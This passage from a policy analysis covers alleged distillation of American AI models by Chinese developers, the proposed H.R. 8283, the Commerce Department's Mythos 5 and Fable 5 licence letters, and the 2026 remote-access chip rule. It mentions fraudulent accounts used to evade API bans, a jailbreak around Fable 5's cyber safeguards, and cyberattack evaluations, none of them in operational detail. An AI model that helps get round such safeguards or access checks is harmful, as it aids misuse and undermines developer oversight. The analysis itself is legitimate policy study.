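The agencies are making a claim about importance as well as scale when they use the word "core". CNAS infers something similar, mainly from the accused companies' behaviour. These companies are technically skilled and compete in a harsh market, so their considerable efforts to keep access would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they were getting little in return. CNAS adds that China has fewer specialist firms selling expert-written training data than the United States, so its developers have more need for a substitute. It also warns that once one Chinese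 company has absorbed a teacher model's abilities and published its own model, others can distil that one freely.

The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that the answers were worth more to the companies than they cost. Because the answers cost very little compared with training a frontier model, a modest improvement would have justified the effort.

IAPS also regards distillation as a leak in the export controls, but acknowledges more doubt. It says that a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student model's earlier training and do not always improve the student, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. That last doubt looks weaker if, as Anthropic reported, DeepSeek was using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

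Lambert accepts that some Chinese companies are abusing APIs and wants the abuse stopped, but objects to the phrase "distillation attack". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert proposes calling the conduct jailbreaking or abuse, because distillation is a standard part of training. Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly". Nvidia's Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight ones. Modern training has so many stages that a teacher model's contribution is hard to trace. A developer might use a GPT model to help build a small tool that converts PDFs into text, use the tool to prepare a large dataset, and train a new model on it. It is unclear whether that new model counts as distilled from GPT. Lambert has an interest in the question, since the Allen Institute's own Olmo models learned partly from closed models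 and could suffer under a broad crackdown.

Sokhansanj objects to the word "theft" on similar grounds. The distiller never gets the weights or the source code, and an answer that any customer can obtain is hard to call a trade secret. On this view, the clearest wrongdoing is using false identities and evading bans.

Chinese officials made a version of the same defence in private in July 2026, when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side called distillation a standard development technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), made the exchange public in November. The Chinese officials were right that the technique is standard, and the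 American agencies also accept that it has legitimate uses, but this does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one of the smaller projects, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organise such work. Developers are therefore at least trying to transfer agentic skills, but these projects provide little evidence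 of how well the skills hold up in longer tasks.

A US official told Reuters that Washington regarded industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two other Reuters sources, both familiar with Chinese developers, called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a measurement of its effect, and each side had an obvious reason to prefer its version.

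There is more agreement that distillation creates dependence. The Shanghai researchers cautioned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Lambert relays the writer Kevin Xu's suggestion that American companies might even benefit, because rivals who are used to distilling will never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued in an April 2026 memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). It is less clear that a student model loses anything when its developer loses access, since the model keeps what it has already learned and the developer only loses the chance to distill from the next teacher model.

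### Kimi K3 and the remaining gap

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, claiming it matched leading Western models such as Claude Fable 5. Accusations that Moonshot had achieved this through distillation followed immediately, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. The British and American government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later.

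The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, at 24 percent. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest American models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

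The other test was a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven out of ten.

The evaluators called these results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only some of their tests, and their overall cyber score for it rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The gap may also be closing. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reported a separate UK AISI analysis that found open-weight models' cyber abilities had moved closer to those of closed models during 2026.

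These scores cannot show how much distillation contributed without an estimate of how K3 would have done on its own. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack. Distillation added nine steps if K3 would have reached step 8 without any American outputs, but only one if it would have reached step 16. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 lags in cyberattacks. The evaluators did not draw that conclusion, and a shortage of chips or a decision to concentrate on other skills could have left the same gap. CNAS makes this point about Chinese models generally, which do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distilling those skills would produce that pattern, but so would developers putting their effort there.

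Safeguards also complicate the comparison. UK AISI and CAISI switched them off in the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A distiller asking for help with attacks would presumably get many refusals and so have fewer good examples to train on. Someone with the weights would not have that problem. K3 fell well short of the best American models on both tests, even though Moonshot added its own research to whatever it had distilled from other models. As of July 2026, Moonshot had not found a full substitute for the weights, at least for cyberattacks.

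## April to December 2026: from controlling weights to controlling access and computing power

On April 15, 2026, two months after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published their accusations, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). The bill would punish foreign companies for distilling American models without permission, even if no weights left the country. Its cosponsor was John Moolenaar, whose committee had accused DeepSeek a year earlier. The House referred the bill to the Committee on Foreign Affairs.

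### H.R. 8283

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
- use fraudulent or unauthorized credentials
- break terms of use that specifically prohibit training other models on the outputs

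The definition exempts training that complies with the owner's terms or that the owner has expressly authorized. It therefore depends heavily on contracts that private companies write. A developer could widen or narrow the conduct that exposes foreigners to sanctions by editing its terms of service. The definition also sets no minimum number of queries, so a university project that collected a few thousand answers could fall under it.

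A developer can see the queries but not what a rival does with the answers, so it can rarely prove that the answers were used for training. The bill would let officials infer the purpose of the queries from circumstances such as their volume and timing, whether they focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of many accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic's account of MiniMax, which describes 13 million exchanges aimed mostly at agentic coding, would fit several of these.

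The bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify those who carry out extraction attacks and the foreign sellers of fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of the attackers, and the president could then freeze their property in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them. Extraction itself would not become a crime, but anyone who broke those sanctions would face the penalties in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Most of the bill is aimed at China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreigner who carries out such an attack, so a French developer could face sanctions too.

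A committee of officials would also vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. As introduced, the bill requires that vote only for attacks that officials identify after the first assessment, so a company named in that assessment could face sanctions without a vote on listing it. Listing might not hurt a Chinese AI developer much, because BIS already required a licence to send it advanced chips. By July 2026, BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures that S&P Global (2026) reported.

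### The Mythos and Fable letter

The Commerce Department restricted access to American models two months after Huizenga introduced the bill, for reasons that had little to do with distillation. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, its most powerful model, and Fable 5, a version that it had blocked from doing cybersecurity tasks. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

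This was an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule. BIS has regularly used such letters to stop American chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

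Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. In the letter, he did not explain how the two models created that risk, or why a rule about a handful of countries justified a restriction on foreigners everywhere.

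Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's version, which was that Amazon had raised the jailbreak problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". None of these explanations involved distillation.

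On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the restrictions in a second letter. It let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but kept the controls on Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to DW. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

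### Is a reply to a prompt an export?

BIS had long ago answered this question for ordinary software. In advisory opinions from 2009 onwards, it told companies that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if the users could not download the software or receive code or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An API customer seems to be in much the same position. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then pending in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

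Export controls apply to foreigners inside the United States only when technology or source code is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to a release. But it also suggests the Commerce Department could respond that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because someone who collects enough replies can reproduce the model's abilities. The argument that distillation gets around controls on weights would then become a legal reason for a much wider control.

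Harvard Law Review argues that existing law weighs against this. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source code. If making that laborious reconstruction possible doesn't count as an export, it is hard to see why making distillation possible should. But the comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country does count as an export. For a distiller in Shanghai, the advisory opinions on remote access are probably the bigger obstacle to the department's case.

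Another theory bases export controls on what a model's output contains. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review also credits Rozenshtein with the idea that a single output might be controlled technology if someone needs the information in it to develop a controlled item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* goes further and says existing law clearly covers such outputs. It describes how the Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers with straightforward questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information in at least one category that probably counted as controlled defence data. On this view, the developer is the exporter and may be liable even if a user tricked the model.

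That argument works well for missile guidance, but it would do little about distillation. Anthropic said the Chinese companies had mostly asked for coding, reasoning and tool use. A distiller could collect millions of replies like a bug fix for a web page without receiving any controlled technology. To cover all of those replies, BIS would have to treat access itself as the export.

An ordinary reply from a model was probably not an export under the rules as written in June 2026, although handing over the weights probably was. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

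### What an access control can stop, and what it costs

ECCN 4E091 did not apply to distillation because a distiller never receives the model's weights. A licence requirement on access applies to the model's replies, which a distiller needs. It also puts the legal risk on the American developer before the replies are sent, while H.R. 8283 would punish foreign companies afterwards.

However, a distiller with a convincing American identity could get past a licensing system, just as the fraudulent accounts had got past Anthropic's own ban on customers in China. The June control fully blocked access only because Anthropic turned the models off, and distillers could still query Anthropic's older models or those of its competitors. The shutdown was also brief, and if US agencies were right in September that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to train its Kimi models, the shutdown did not keep even that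 model from Moonshot for long.

Lawful users lost both models for at least two weeks, and most had to wait until July. Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to "hundreds of millions of people". More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". A narrower order against users in China would have done much less harm, but without better identity checks it would have added little to Anthropic's own ban on them.

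Kessler presented the episode to Congress as a precedent. He said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored a voluntary review process that the president had set up in June. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of public rules that apply to everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser drew a broader conclusion, arguing that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should concentrate on regulating it at home.

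### The November 2026 rule

BIS's next general rule regulated access to chips. American law already stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips without a licence, but they could legally rent the same chips in a data centre in another country because BIS opinions held that remote computing is not an export. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the new rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, when the diversion of chips to China was drawing worldwide attention.

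The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. Officials will decide each application on its merits. The bureau exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it did not consider the same kind of security threat.

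The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule had set a country allowance of 790,000,000 units, or about 50,000 high-end chips. At that ratio of 15,800 units per chip, the new threshold is about 760 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as one. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected centres, although it would struggle to train one large model across them.

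The same rule deleted ECCN 4E091. In its summary, BIS gave no separate reason for dropping the weights control, writing only that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and was now formalising the rescission it had announced in May 2025. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions neither weights nor distillation, but says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it. The weights control was therefore removed along with the rest of an old rule that the administration disliked, and BIS did not cite distillation as evidence that the control couldn't work.

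BIS can still send a developer a letter about a particular model. A letter restricting the export of weights would have a stronger legal basis than the one Anthropic received, because weights are much easier to describe as technology than access is.

### How much computing power a distiller needs

International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) presented distillation as a new challenge to the chip restrictions. If a student model needs little training, limits on chips might not stop it either. The new threshold allows a rough check of this. If each of 760 rented chips performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek's chips, together they would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day.

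| Task | Operations | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of answers | 4.2 × 10^21 | about 4 hours |
| Train the same model on 325 billion tokens, the top estimate for MiniMax's collection | 1.4 × 10^23 | about 5 days |
| Train the 70-billion-parameter base model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 8 months |
| Reach the old threshold for controlled weights | 10^26 | about 10 years |

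The objection holds for the distillation step. A company that stayed under the threshold could still take less than a week to train a model on every answer MiniMax allegedly collected. Training a much larger student model would take longer, but probably not long enough for the limit to matter.

The limit matters more outside that step, because a company that wants a frontier model also needs chips to train the base model, run experiments that fail, do reinforcement learning and serve its customers. It can start from a downloaded open-weight model instead of training its own base, but many of the best of these models come from Chinese companies that need chips to make them.

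Those companies behave as if chips still matter. Will DePue examined the published weights of their models in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Before training, a developer fills a model with random starting values, and traces of these survive in the finished weights. DePue looked for hardware that would reproduce the traces. In six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, the traces matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars companies from exporting to China. The match shows which hardware created the starting values, but DePue acknowledges that it doesn't prove the companies also trained the models on those chips.

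US agencies have accused three of those four companies of distillation. If answers from American models could replace computing power, the companies would have less reason to seek restricted chips, though they might still want them to serve users. DePue's finding also means that the chip controls leak. The government responded to such leaks by tightening the controls, so a leak through distillation was not in itself a reason to stop controlling weights.

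### The old threshold after Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, two weeks after BIS removed ECCN 4E091, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The entry would not have covered those models, though some of them had advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had typically been too high.

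Even with full enforcement, then, Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of its 2026 models to almost anyone without a licence under ECCN 4E091. The exceptions would have been models that learned so much from a larger closed model that BIS's counting rule added the larger model's operations to their own. BIS had set the threshold to cover the next generation of models, but much of that generation fell below it.

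More efficient training weakens the chip limits too, but less. A model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the old threshold, would still occupy 760 chips for about two years. Kaplan, too, called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A new weights control could use a lower threshold, but it would then cover many models no better than ones anyone can download. Lutnick's letter avoided this problem by naming two models, but that approach only works for one company at a time. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use a temporary category in the control list to publish technical criteria for the models it is concerned about. If those criteria were based on what a model can do, BIS would need test results before it could tell a developer whether its weights required a licence.
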